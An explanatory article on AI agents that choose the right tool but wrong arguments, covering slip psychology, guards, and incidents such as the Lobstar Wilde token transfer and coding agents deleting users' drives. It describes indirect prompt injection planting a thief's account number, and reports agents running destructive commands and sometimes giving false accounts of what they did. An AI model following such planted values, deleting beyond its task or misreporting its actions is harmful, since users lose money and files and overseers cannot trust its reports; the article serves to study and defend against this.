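# Teaching AI agents to notice wrong arguments in otherwise correct actions

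## What a right action with a wrong argument is

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person and acts on it, such as by sending emails, booking flights, editing files or moving money. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines agents in its glossary of attacks on machine learning as programs that "undertake self-directed actions in service of a larger, externally-specified goal". Most current agents run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text to produce text in reply. Sometimes an agent chooses the action its user wanted but gets one detail wrong. For example, it might make a payment the user asked for but send the money to a stranger, or delete the wrong folder when asked to delete one. This can happen by accident, because the request didn't specify something, or because somebody planted false information where the agent would read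 it.

### How an agent makes a tool call

A language model by itself only writes text. To let it act, a developer gives it tools, which are functions in a computer program, such as one that transfers money. Each tool has a name and a schema, a machine-readable list of its parameters, which are the slots to fill in before the function can run. The value in a slot is called an argument. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to other software. Its specification, *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model picks the tool and fills in the slots.

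Suppose a user owes her friend Daniel $30 and types "Pay Daniel the $30 I owe him". (The example adapts one from She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*.) Her agent has two tools, `find_contact` and `transfer_money`. The application sends her request to the model along with a description of both. The model replies with a request to run `find_contact` on the name "Daniel". The application runs the search, which turns up one entry, Daniel Reyes, with an account number, and passes that entry back to the model. The model then produces a second tool call:

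```json
{
  "name": "transfer_money",
  "input": {
    "recipient": "Daniel Reyes",
    "account_number": "20417736",
    "amount": 30,
    "currency": "USD"
  }
}
```

No money has moved yet, because the call is only text. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, an Anthropic guide for developers building on its Claude models. The application reads the call, runs the transfer and sends the model the bank's response, perhaps a status of "completed" and a reference number. The model then either makes another tool call or ends the loop by writing a closing message to the user.

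*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the same loop into six steps, two of them optional (fetching documents from a database, and reasoning about what to do next). In this account, everything the model works from, including the user's request and the contact entry, ends up in one running text, the context. Writing the call and running it are separate steps, so something can still stop the payment between them.

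### The same payment, wrong in three ways

| Call | Recipient | Account | Amount | Origin of the wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | Daniel Reyes | 20417736 | 30 | – |
| Error | Daniel Reyes | 20417736 | **300** | Nothing in the context supports it |
| Unresolved ambiguity | **Daniel Reed** | **51190428** | 30 | A second Daniel in the address book |
| Manipulation | Daniel Reyes | **88350912** | 30 | A note planted in an email |

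The $300 call is the simplest case. The user wrote $30 and the model wrote 300, though no one had tricked it. She and colleagues use the same figures as an example of what they call parameter-level misalignment, where the agent selects the correct tool but gives it values that are incorrect or have no basis in the context. It resembles what psychologists call a slip, in which the intention is right but the action is carried out wrongly.

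If the address book holds two Daniels and the agent picks one without asking, the call to Daniel Reed is closer to a mistake in the psychologists' sense, because the agent faithfully carries out a faulty plan. She and colleagues class such cases as interpretation-level misalignment and trace them to underspecification, meaning that the request and the context together don't settle what the agent should do. They distinguish this from ambiguity in the strict sense, which is a property of the words. "Pay Daniel" was a perfectly good instruction while the user knew only one Daniel. It became underspecified when the user saved a second one, although the wording hadn't changed. Everyday usage doesn't separate the two ideas, and for a payment the agent should ask the user in either case.

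Suppose the agent searches the user's mailbox for Daniel's latest bank details and finds a planted message saying that he has changed banks and now takes payments at 88350912. A thief wrote the message and owns the account. This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants text in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to change what the agent does. In a direct injection, by contrast, the attacker types into the system as its user.

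Applications do mark which parts of the context come from the user and which from a tool, but the attack still works because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the model processes the whole context as one sequence, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text. Many demonstrations of the attack aim at something flagrant. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes instructions that lead an agent to "complete a different and potentially harmful task", such as emailing the user's files to an outsider. The note about Daniel's bank doesn't change the task, and the user still gets a transfer. Wang and colleagues call this variant parameter manipulation (also called parameter poisoning). In one of their examples, the agent picks up a fraudulent account number while filling in an otherwise legitimate call.

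All three are wrong-argument calls. In each, the agent uses the right tool and gives every value in a form the tool accepts, but at least one value differs from what the user intended.

### Why a format check passes all of them

The schema for `transfer_money` might require a recipient as text, an eight-digit account number, an amount greater than zero and a currency from a short list, and allow no other arguments. Software can check a call against such a schema mechanically. The validator in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), a method for improving tool calls, runs the usual checks. It tests whether the function exists, the argument names match the defined ones, all required values are present, and each value has the right data type.

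Every call in the table is schema-valid, just as the correct one is, because 300 is a number greater than zero and 51190428 and 88350912 both have eight digits.

Developers can go further and rule out format errors altogether. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that restricts the model, while it generates the call, to output that the schema permits. A booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers will then get the number 2 and never the word "two", which could crash a function that expects a number. But the setting also allows 3 when two people are travelling. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, distinguishes format validity, which is whether the call parses under the schema, from semantic correctness, which is whether it is the right function with the right arguments. A schema guarantees only format validity.

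A tighter schema would help somewhat. A $100 cap would stop the $300 payment, and would also stop the user from paying her rent. Restricting payments to accounts already in the address book would block the thief's account but still allow Daniel Reed's. The developer writes the schema before the user has asked for anything, so it can describe what all acceptable payments have in common but can't include the fact that she owes $30 to one particular Daniel today.

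### Wrong tools, malformed calls and harmful requests

Agents fail in other ways too, and a method that catches one kind of failure may do nothing for another.

When the agent chooses the wrong tool, the action itself is wrong. In the original version of the Daniel example, the user asks the agent to *request* $30 from him, but the agent proposes sending him $30. A checker could catch this by comparing the tool's name with the user's instruction, without looking at any arguments.

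A malformed call breaks the tool's rules. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a work on analysing agent failures, lists the typical cases: missing required parameters, invalid types, unknown actions, and tools that aren't on the list the agent received. These failures are easy to notice because they produce errors. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives an example in which the model asks for the weather without giving a location. The application returns an error that names the missing parameter, and the model tries again with the location included.

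A malformed call can still have the right content. In *Better Models* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher describes using a coding agent in which two recent Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields to their file edits. The edits were usually correct, but the tool rejected them because the extra fields didn't fit the schema. The $300 transfer, by contrast, goes through because it is well formed, even though its content is wrong.

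In a harmful request, the user wants the harm. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's output, and classes it among attacks by the system's own primary user. If such an attack succeeds, the arguments match exactly what the user intended. In a wrong-argument call, the user wants something innocent and the call doesn't deliver it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore offers little protection against wrong arguments. If a user asks an agent to pay a friend $30 and it sends $300, neither the request nor the payment looks dangerous.

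### Why the error is hard to see

A user who glances at the agent's activity sees a transfer, which is what she asked for. If the agent had started emailing her files to an unknown address, the action alone would have shown her that something was wrong. When only an argument is wrong, everything else in the call is correct, and she has to check one field against something she remembers. Two of the faulty calls even name the right Daniel. To spot the thief's account, she would have to remember or look up her friend's account number.

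Attackers can exploit this. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term near-target prompt injection for attacks that seek an outcome resembling the legitimate one but with an incorrect or harmful change. In its example, an assistant drafts a workshop announcement from planning notes. An attacker could add an instruction to the notes to drop the announcement and print HACKED, which any reader would notice. The attacker could instead ask for the same announcement with the start moved from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m., which only a reader who knew the real time would catch. The paper suggests that a system might reject the first instruction because it plainly abandons the task, but follow the second because it looks relevant.

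Afterwards, the evidence usually suggests that nothing went wrong. A tool can return an error for some bad values, for example when an account doesn't exist or the user has too little money. But if her balance covers $300 and the account is real, the bank carries out the order and returns "completed". That result goes into the context, and the model writes its closing message with a successful transfer on record. A malformed call would leave an error in the log, but this one leaves the same trace as a correct payment, so the first sign of the mistake may be Daniel asking where his money is.

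### Where a check can sit

The model only proposes a call and other software runs it, so the agent, a guard, or a person can check the call before any money moves.

The agent can review its own call before submitting it. It has the whole conversation, including the original "$30", so in principle it can find the extra zero. It can also notice two Daniels in the search results and ask which one she means. But it reviews the call from the same context that produced it, so if that context contains the thief's message, the planted number may look well supported.

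A guard is a program or model, separate from the agent, that inspects a proposed tool call and can stop it. The guard from She and colleagues inspects each call before it runs, and blocks a doubtful one or asks the user to confirm it. A guard can be anything from a fixed rule to a second language model, but its effectiveness depends heavily on what it examines. One that checks only whether the agent may use `transfer_money` will approve every row in the table. Wang and colleagues note that parameter manipulation often gets past defences that verify only the action, because it leaves the type of action correct. The bank's own software can also act as a guard, but it normally receives the call without the conversation, so it can't check the amount against the $30 the user typed.

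The remaining check is a person, usually the user, who approves or refuses the call at a confirmation prompt. Only the user knows for certain which Daniel she meant. The Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. A later revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), advises applications to ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and to show the user the tool's inputs before the call. It recommends showing the inputs because of the risk of leaking data, but a user who reads them would also see the 300.

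Any of these checks can fail in two ways. It can miss a wrong call and let it through, or it can raise a false alarm by stopping or questioning a correct call. Engineers often report the share of wrong calls let through as the false negative rate and the share of correct calls stopped as the false positive rate. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a check that blocks every call has no misses and one that blocks no calls has no false alarms.

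How often wrong calls occur also matters. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are wrong, and its guard misses one wrong call in ten and raises a false alarm on one correct call in twenty. The guard will stop 90 wrong transfers, let 10 through, and also stop 495 correct ones. About 85% of its warnings are then false, and a user who gets used to that may start approving flagged transfers without checking them.

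The example of the two Daniels shows why false alarms are hard to count. If the agent guesses and happens to pick Daniel Reyes, the call is correct because every value matches what the user intended, so a guard that interrupts to ask "which Daniel?" has technically raised a false alarm. Most people would want that question anyway. She et al. allow for this in their measurements by not counting every interruption of a successful run as a false positive, since a run can reach the expected result even though the request never made clear what the agent should do.

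## Why people make slips and fail to notice them

People make this kind of error too, and psychologists studied it long before language models could call tools. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) gives texting the wrong person as an example of a slip. The sender performed the intended action but got one detail wrong. Slips are common. The 189 healthy volunteers in *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals* recorded an average of 6.4 each in a week.

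The cognitive psychologist Donald Norman developed a theory of how slips arise. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), he examined about 1,000 incidents, including 200 he had gathered himself and others from earlier collections of everyday errors and pilots' errors. His own collection included only slips that someone wrote down immediately afterwards, with as much detail as possible about what the person had been thinking.

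### From an intention to an action

In Norman's theory, schemas control what people do. A schema is an organised piece of memory that can guide part of an action, such as braking or following a route, and is unrelated to the schemas that list a tool's parameters. When someone decides to drive home, that intention is what Norman calls a parent schema. It activates child schemas for the parts of the drive, such as keeping to a speed, avoiding obstacles and taking the right turns. A schema can also pass particular values to another schema it activates.

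An activated schema runs only when the situation matches its trigger conditions well enough. The more active the schema is, the looser the match can be. This is how a practised driver can chat to a passenger on the way home. The driver has only decided to go home, and the child schemas mostly run by themselves when their conditions are met.

The same arrangement makes slips possible. Norman gives the example of driving to the fish store, which takes him along nearly the same route as driving home. He needs an extra schema to make him turn off at the right point. If that schema isn't active enough when he gets there, he drives home without the fish.

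### Where slips begin

Norman sorts slips by the stage at which they begin.

| Stage | Type of slip | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | Mode error: misjudging the situation | Picking up the office phone and bellowing "Come in" |
| | Description error: specifying the action too loosely | Putting the sugar bowl's lid on a coffee cup |
| Activating schemas | Capture error: a familiar habit replaces the intended action | Counting pages "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King" after playing cards |
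| | Data-driven error: something in view sets off an action | Dialling the number on a nearby door |
| | Associative error: one idea brings up a related one | Saying "Lick Observatory" while picturing Palomar |
| | Loss of activation: part of the intention fades | Staring into the refrigerator and wondering why |
| Triggering schemas | False triggering: an active schema runs at the wrong time | Counting steps on a run and answering "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" |
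| | Failure to trigger: an active schema never runs | Forgetting to post a letter |

Many slips fit more than one row, and Norman thinks most have several causes. He gives no percentages, because observers are selective about which slips they write down.

Description errors are the slips that come closest to a right action with a wrong argument. The person has a suitable intention but specifies the object so loosely that something else fits too. One person in Norman's collection meant to measure out rice but poured cooking oil into the measuring cup; both were in glass containers on the same counter. Another threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which had a similar shape but was in a different room. Pouring and throwing were the right actions. The theory explains why the wrong object tends to resemble the right one, but not why a person confuses two particular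 objects on a particular day.

In the data-driven example, a man assigning a room to a visitor was standing in front of the room and wanted to phone the department secretary with its number. He dialled the room number in front of him instead of the secretary's number, even though he knew hers well because it had been his own for four years.

In a capture error, a stronger habit takes over from a similar intended action. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, calls these errors strong habit intrusions and estimates that they make up about 40% of absent-minded slips. In Wales in 1982, for example, a bus driver took a double-decker along a route he usually drove in a single-decker. The bus hit a low railway bridge, which sheared off the top deck and killed six people.

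When an intention loses activation, the person may carry on without it. One of Norman's informants walked to the bedroom, couldn't remember why, and went back to the dining room, saw a pair of dirty glasses, and remembered meaning to clean them. Sometimes only the order goes wrong. A student at a salad bar had a five-dollar bill in one hand and some stray croutons in the other. He meant to eat the croutons and pay with the bill, but put the croutons on his tray and the bill in his mouth.

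### Slips, lapses and mistakes

James Reason classifies errors by what the person intended. If the action didn't go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. A slip is a failure to carry out the action correctly, while a lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to do it. If the action went as planned but the plan was inadequate, the error is a mistake.

His medical examples show why the distinction matters for wrong arguments. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who applies the wrong formula when adjusting an antibiotic for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake. Either error could put a wrong number on the prescription, and a reader couldn't tell from the number alone which kind it was. But only the first physician could find the error by comparing the prescription with the dose he intended.

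The line between slips and mistakes isn't always sharp. In *Errors in Human Performance*, Norman (1980) defined mistakes as errors in forming an intention and slips as errors in carrying one out, and he listed "description mistakes" as mistakes. A year later he classed description errors as slips. The same uncertainty applies to the case of the two Daniels, where "Daniel" was too loose a description to pick out one person.

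Reason considers the situation in which an error occurs at least as important as the person's state of mind. Train drivers occasionally see a red signal as green because it has always been green at that point. After an interruption, people misjudge how far they had got and skip or repeat a step. *Distraction and action slips in an everyday task* (Botvinick and Bylsma, 2005) reports that a momentary distraction towards the middle of a subtask is particularly likely to lead to a later slip.

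People can also give a wrong answer because of what came just before it. In a children's game that Reason describes, one player asks questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, then asks what the white of an egg is called, and most people say "yolk".

Reason's general explanation is under-specification. When the mental processes behind an action are incomplete because of inattention, forgetting or missing knowledge, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. That response is usually a good guess, but when it is wrong, the error tends to look normal.

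The evidence on stress is less clear. Reason says that stressors such as fatigue, fear and noise make errors more likely, but in the diary study of 189 volunteers, perceived stress didn't correlate with the number of slips. In his 1980 report, Norman suspected that more skilled people are more prone to slips, and Reason calls absent-mindedness the penalty for being able to run routine actions automatically.

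### How people notice a slip

To notice a slip, a person needs feedback about what is happening and a way to compare it with what they intended. Norman points out that this is difficult because the feedback and the intention are often at different levels of detail. A driver who turns the steering wheel moves one hand up and the other down, but can't tell from those movements alone whether the car is on the way home. He concludes that people must monitor their actions at several levels at once. When someone speaks, for example, one process might check the pronunciation and another the choice of words.

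People miss a slip when they check their action at the wrong level. One driver wanted a passenger to adjust the van's side mirror but said, "Please adjust the window." Several times, the confused passenger asked what he should do and the driver repeated the request, still saying "window". Norman attributes this to the driver monitoring whether he had said the word clearly, which he had.

Some monitoring happens without awareness. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, played words to people who had under two seconds to type each one, and then asked whether they had made an error. In the second experiment, people pressed backspace in 3,817 trials that contained errors, but reported no error in 394 of them. The error's position in the word made little difference to how often this happened, so Pinet and Nozari rejected the explanation that people had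 forgotten their errors.

Abigail Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), which draws on her diary collection of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, distinguishes errors that people notice from the action itself, from its outcome, or because something prevents them from continuing. In examples from *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005), a typist may notice a wrong keystroke from the action itself, without looking at the screen, while a person with the wrong key notices because they can't open the door. Noticing an error from its outcome requires more, because the person has to have expected a different result, be able to see the actual one, pay attention to it, and connect it with what they did.

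*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) cites a diary study in which Sellen asked 75 people to report their errors. People noticed 39.5% of the errors from their outcomes, only 11.2% from the action itself, and 7.6% from physical or other limits. Another person had to intervene in 15.6%. The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen treated separately. Most of the errors came to light without outside help, but diaries can't include errors that nobody discovered.

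Laboratory studies also measure how many errors people miss. Alexander describes an experiment by Carl Martin Allwood in which 16 people thought aloud while solving statistics problems. They found 87% of their execution errors, which are similar to slips, but only 52% of their method errors. In another experiment, by Antonio Rizzo and colleagues, 16 people using a database made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097 of them, or 86%. In one version of the task, they missed 5% of slips and lapses but 32% of mistakes due to lack of knowledge. In the other version, the rates were much closer, at 16% and 18%.

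Detection rates vary widely with the task. Pinet and Nozari's hurried typists reported 68–69% of their errors, even though they could see what they had typed. In *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design* (Zapf et al., 1994), computer users noticed 96.5% of errors in a field study and fewer in experiments. The computer system helped with at most 22% of detections, and half of all errors could be detected only by the users.

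People can miss nearly all their errors when they get no feedback. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander summarises, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, including skipped and wrong doses. The nurses noticed none of them, partly because they worked from medication cards without checking them against the physicians' original orders. If a patient got worse after an error, staff could attribute it to the illness.

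Feedback can also arrive late. A woman in Norman's collection poured her orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it, and noticed the mistake only when she wanted coffee and saw the remains of the juice.

Feedback can even be false. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* describes experiments by Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump in which software secretly altered what typists saw on the screen. When asked, the typists said they had made the errors the software added, and they didn't report the real errors it corrected. But their typing slowed down only after the real errors, so some part of the typing system was still registering what their fingers had done.

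People sometimes notice an error while making it and still don't stop. *The Psychology of Slips* (Sellen and Norman, 1992) quotes someone who locked a door and then put the chain on, while thinking the whole time that this wasn't the plan.

In her own study, Alexander analysed 245 incident reports from commercial airline crews. In one, air traffic control had cleared an aircraft to descend to 8,000 feet. The captain understood and meant to enter 8,000, but entered 3,000. Only a fifth of the errors in the reports were slips like this. Among the slips where she could tell who noticed, controllers caught 26, the other crew member 11 and the pilot responsible 6. Alexander thinks that pilots usually correct their own slips before there is anything worth reporting, so the reports contain the exceptions.

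Mistakes are harder to notice because, as Blavier and colleagues explain, they don't conflict with the person's plan. Only the outcome or another person can reveal them. In Alexander's example, a pilot misunderstands a clearance and flies to the altitude he believes he was given, so he can't detect the mismatch. The controller can detect it because he knows both the altitude assigned and the altitude flown. Blavier and colleagues also cite research by David Woods, in which operators readily caught their own errors of execution but needed someone with a fresh view to catch a wrong diagnosis.

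### How far the comparison with agents goes

Norman, Reason and Sellen wrote about people. Applying their ideas to AI agents is an inference, and the percentages above aren't estimates of how often agents notice their errors.

With that caveat, some wrong-argument calls look like slips. The $300 transfer is much like the captain's 3,000 feet. Deleting the folder `reports_old` instead of `old_reports` is something like putting the lid on the wrong container. Copying an invoice number into the amount field because the invoice was the last thing the agent read would be like dialling the number on the door. Norman's idea that one schema passes values to another also resembles a tool call with its arguments.

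But similar errors can have different causes. Norman explains slips through habits, competing schemas and fading memory, and none of these studies tested whether language models go wrong for comparable reasons. A person who forgets why he walked into the bedroom has temporarily lost the intention, whereas the user's request normally stays in the agent's context word for word, so a check can refer to it even if the model makes poor use of it. An observer can also read an agent's call before it runs, but can't inspect a person's action, such as pouring oil into a measuring cup, before it happens.

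A larger difference is that a person who makes a slip is acting on their own intention, while an agent has to infer the user's intention from her words and whatever else it has read. A tool call can therefore match the agent's interpretation and still not be what she intended.

This is why a poisoned value resembles a mistake. Once the agent has accepted the thief's message about Daniel's new bank, it intends to pay account 88350912. When it compares the call with that intention, it finds no conflict, just as the pilot who misheard the clearance found none.

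Even this comparison is imperfect, because mistakes in Reason's sense come from a person's own bad rules or missing knowledge, whereas the thief chose this value to look right. An accounts clerk who believes a forged letter is probably a closer match. An agent that drops its task to follow a planted instruction looks more like a person making a data-driven error, since something it has just read triggers an unplanned action.

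Rereading the context will therefore help with only some errors. An agent that goes back to the user's "$30" can notice the extra zero in its call. But if it compares the call with its own earlier note saying "pay Daniel $300", it will probably confirm the error, as the nurses did when they relied on their cards. If it is just asked to repeat the call, it may give the same answer again, like the driver who kept saying "window".

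Even the user's original message isn't enough to catch the poisoned account number, because it never contained an account number. The agent has to check the number against something the thief didn't write, such as the entry in the user's address book. A second model that reads the whole context would also read the thief's message, so it may not offer the fresh view that Woods's operators needed.

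## Recorded cases of agents acting on a wrong value

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger all the tokens it held of one cryptocurrency. The stranger had asked for about $320, and the tokens were worth hundreds of thousands of dollars on paper.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000, an account on X and permission to do anything. He published his own account of what happened, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under the name pashpashpash.

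Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent made a habit of choosing people who begged in its replies on X, buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to them. On 22 February, one of them wrote that his uncle had tetanus and asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana network, to pay for treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of the token, then sent him its whole balance of the token, which ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, reported as 52,439,283 tokens.

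Pash values the transfer at roughly $450,000. ForkLog, another cryptocurrency site, puts it at about $250,000 and reports that the recipient got only about $40,000 for the tokens, because selling so many at once pushed the price down. The price soon recovered, and the same tokens were worth $440,000 by the time ForkLog published its story. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports no sign that anyone had reversed the transfer.

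There are two explanations. Pash blames a restart. The agent's session had crashed because the name in one tool call was longer than the 200 characters the model's provider allowed, and the provider then rejected every request containing it. Pash had to open a new session. The agent still had its files on disk and could read transcripts of the old conversations, so it soon resumed giving tokens away. But it had never written down that it already owned about 52 million of them. OpenClaw, the software running the agent, normally prompts it to save important facts before condensing a long conversation, but the crash prevented this. After making the $300 purchase, the agent checked its balance, found 52 million tokens and assumed it had just bought them all.

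An X user called Branch suggested the other explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and misread a "raw" number returned by the wallet software. Such software often stores amounts as whole numbers of very small units that a program has to convert. The number sent is 52,439.283 without the decimal point.

Pash's explanation, which doesn't mention a decimal error, fits better. A decimal error would have multiplied the intended gift by a thousand, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the result was exactly what the wallet held. Branch's figure of 52,439 is plausible, since $300 would have bought between 35,000 and 63,000 tokens, depending on whose valuation is right. But Branch may have worked it out backwards from the amount sent. ChainCatcher lists both problems as if they had happened together.

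Some details remain unconfirmed, including how much the agent intended to send. Pash describes the transfer call without quoting it, and the agent wrote on X about sending "four dollars", not 4 SOL.

If Pash is right, the wrong argument was an accurate number from a real tool result. The wallet did hold 52 million tokens, but the agent misunderstood what that number stood for, which makes this a mistake rather than a slip. Rereading the new session's context would probably not have exposed the error, because nothing there contradicted the agent's assumption. The error would have shown up if the agent had compared the balance before and after the purchase, or the value of the transfer with the 4 SOL requested.

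### 290 reports of damaged files

Cases in which agents lost users' files are much better documented than cases in which they lost money. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to users' files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where developers report bugs, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The collection excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

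They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. To classify the causes, they analysed 100 reports by hand and defined each label. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

One report can have several causes, so the counts below overlap. The harness is the program that runs the model's tool calls.

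| Where the cause lies | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | Wrong goal, such as deleting files it should have archived | 76 |
| | Wrong scope, such as deleting a whole project instead of a few files | 50 |
| | Incorrect tool use, such as a badly quoted path | 27 |
| | Instructions ignored or lost from the context | 56 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 |
| Harness (218 reports) | Safeguards that commands got around or that didn't fit the work | 147 |
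| | Fixed rules that were too loose or too strict | 130 |
| User (105 reports) | Automatic approval of actions | 80 |
| | Approval prompts that didn't explain enough | 31 |

The study has no separate category for wrong paths. The closest categories are wrong scope, at 17% of all reports, and incorrect tool use, at 9%. The two can overlap, so together they cover between 17% and 27% of reports. This range is only a rough guide to how common wrong arguments are, because some of these reports involve other errors and some path errors may be counted under the harness instead.

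These percentages aren't error rates either, because people report an agent when it deletes the wrong folder but not when it deletes the right one. The collection includes 97 reports about Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 37 about another coding agent, Cursor. This doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because the study didn't measure how often people used each agent or how readily they complained in public. To calculate an error rate, researchers have to log correct calls as well as wrong ones, which they can do in controlled tests of coding agents.

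Errors that nobody noticed are also mostly missing from these records. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had noticed the harm, 83% had noticed at once, 10% later, and 8% not at all. The unnoticed cases are on record only because security researchers reported them. Psychologists' diaries of slips have the same gap.

The reports are better evidence of how much damage an error can do. Among the incidents and attacks with a known outcome, 40% involved files or secrets that the user couldn't fully recover, and 23% were total losses. Another 31% were easy to undo. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

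### How a path goes wrong

The simplest path error is an extra value. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, posted a command with which Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

`rm -rf` deletes folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation. The first three arguments are ordinary project folders. The fourth, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home directory, which holds nearly all of their files.

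A path can also change on its way to the program that uses it. In November 2025, a photographer in Greece was writing photo-sorting software with Google's Antigravity, a coding tool running on Gemini 3. The agent tried to clear the project's cache and erased his D: drive. The command was `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026). `rmdir` was a reasonable command to use, but the path should have led to one folder inside the project. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) adds that he had switched on Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking, and had most of the files on another drive.

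The agent apologised for having "incorrectly targeted the root of your D: drive", which doesn't explain how that happened. An agent's explanation of its mistake deserves some caution because the model writes it afterwards, and in 11% of the cases that Zhong and colleagues could assess, the agent gave a false account of what it had done. Their list of reports attributes the Antigravity deletion to a bug in handling quotation marks, so the model may have written the right folder at first.

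Cursor users have had the same problem. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a forum thread about a June 2026 version, the agent was supposed to delete one add-on folder but began deleting from the root of the drive. A Cursor employee explained that the command passes through two Windows command-line programs, PowerShell and cmd.exe, and that with certain quotation marks the path can be cut down to the drive's root as it passes between them. Files deleted this way don't go to the Recycle Bin.

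This still happens with newer models. A user on a later version of Cursor, whose agent ran on Grok 4.6, lost about 80 GB after asking the agent to delete some files it had downloaded (*Agent wiped D*). The first attempt failed because one of the programs was still running, and the agent then tried a more forceful command with a badly quoted path. Cursor's staff called it a bug they were already tracking. A better model might quote its paths more carefully, but the fault also depends on how the two Windows programs interpret the text.

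In other cases the path was correct, but the agent was in the wrong folder. The command `rm -rf *` deletes everything in the current folder, so the same text can be correct in one folder and destructive in another. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, the command line lost track of its current folder after the user interrupted Claude Code, and the agent ran this command at the top of the project instead of in a subfolder for build files. In another, the same kind of error destroyed more than 76 commits, or saved versions of the code, that the user hadn't yet copied to a server.

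The Gemini CLI case of July 2025 also turned on the state of the disk. A product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Google's command-line agent to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises his analysis:

1. The agent ran a command to create the folder. The command failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked.
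2. It then moved the files, one at a time, to the folder that didn't exist.
3. When the destination of a Windows `move` command doesn't exist, Windows renames the file to that name instead.
4. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.

The destination matched Gupta's request, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. The false value was the agent's belief that the folder existed. Gupta points out that the agent never checked whether its first command had worked, which it could have done by listing the parent folder's contents.

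### Why the prompt didn't help

A confirmation prompt would have given the user a chance to stop several of these commands, but not necessarily enough information to decide whether to. Zhong and colleagues found that approval prompts show commands rather than their effects on files, and they count this as a cause in 31 reports. In one of their examples, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex asks for approval of a multi-line script with its own error checks, although the script only changes that word. A short command can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

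One report describes a version of Codex whose approval prompt showed only the first of several chained commands, so the user approved the others without seeing them.

The quoting bug is hard to catch in review because the path on the screen may look correct. In the Cursor thread about the add-on folder, another user objected that reviewing the command helps only if you work out exactly how cmd.exe will parse it, "which nobody does mid-task". The employee agreed that the collapse "isn't visible at a glance". The company still recommends making the agent ask before every command, which at least prevents it from deleting a drive unattended.

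Many users have turned off the approval prompts. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, and the researchers think people choose it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. A later section covers experiments on approval, which better measure how much people catch when they do look.

### Who bears the loss

Cases of agents paying the wrong person rarely become public, perhaps partly because customers are more likely to call the bank than to post on a public bug tracker, as developers often do about lost files. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026), an August article on trading agents, describes a bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, apparently the Lobstar Wilde case again. News coverage in the autumn was mostly about who would pay if an agent made such a mistake with a bank customer's money.

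Major US banks are changing their terms to make customers fully liable for incorrect transfers by AI assistants, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). Inteligencia's *AI Agent Liability* (2026) lists Citi, PNC and Citizens among them. California is examining whether such terms unfairly shift losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

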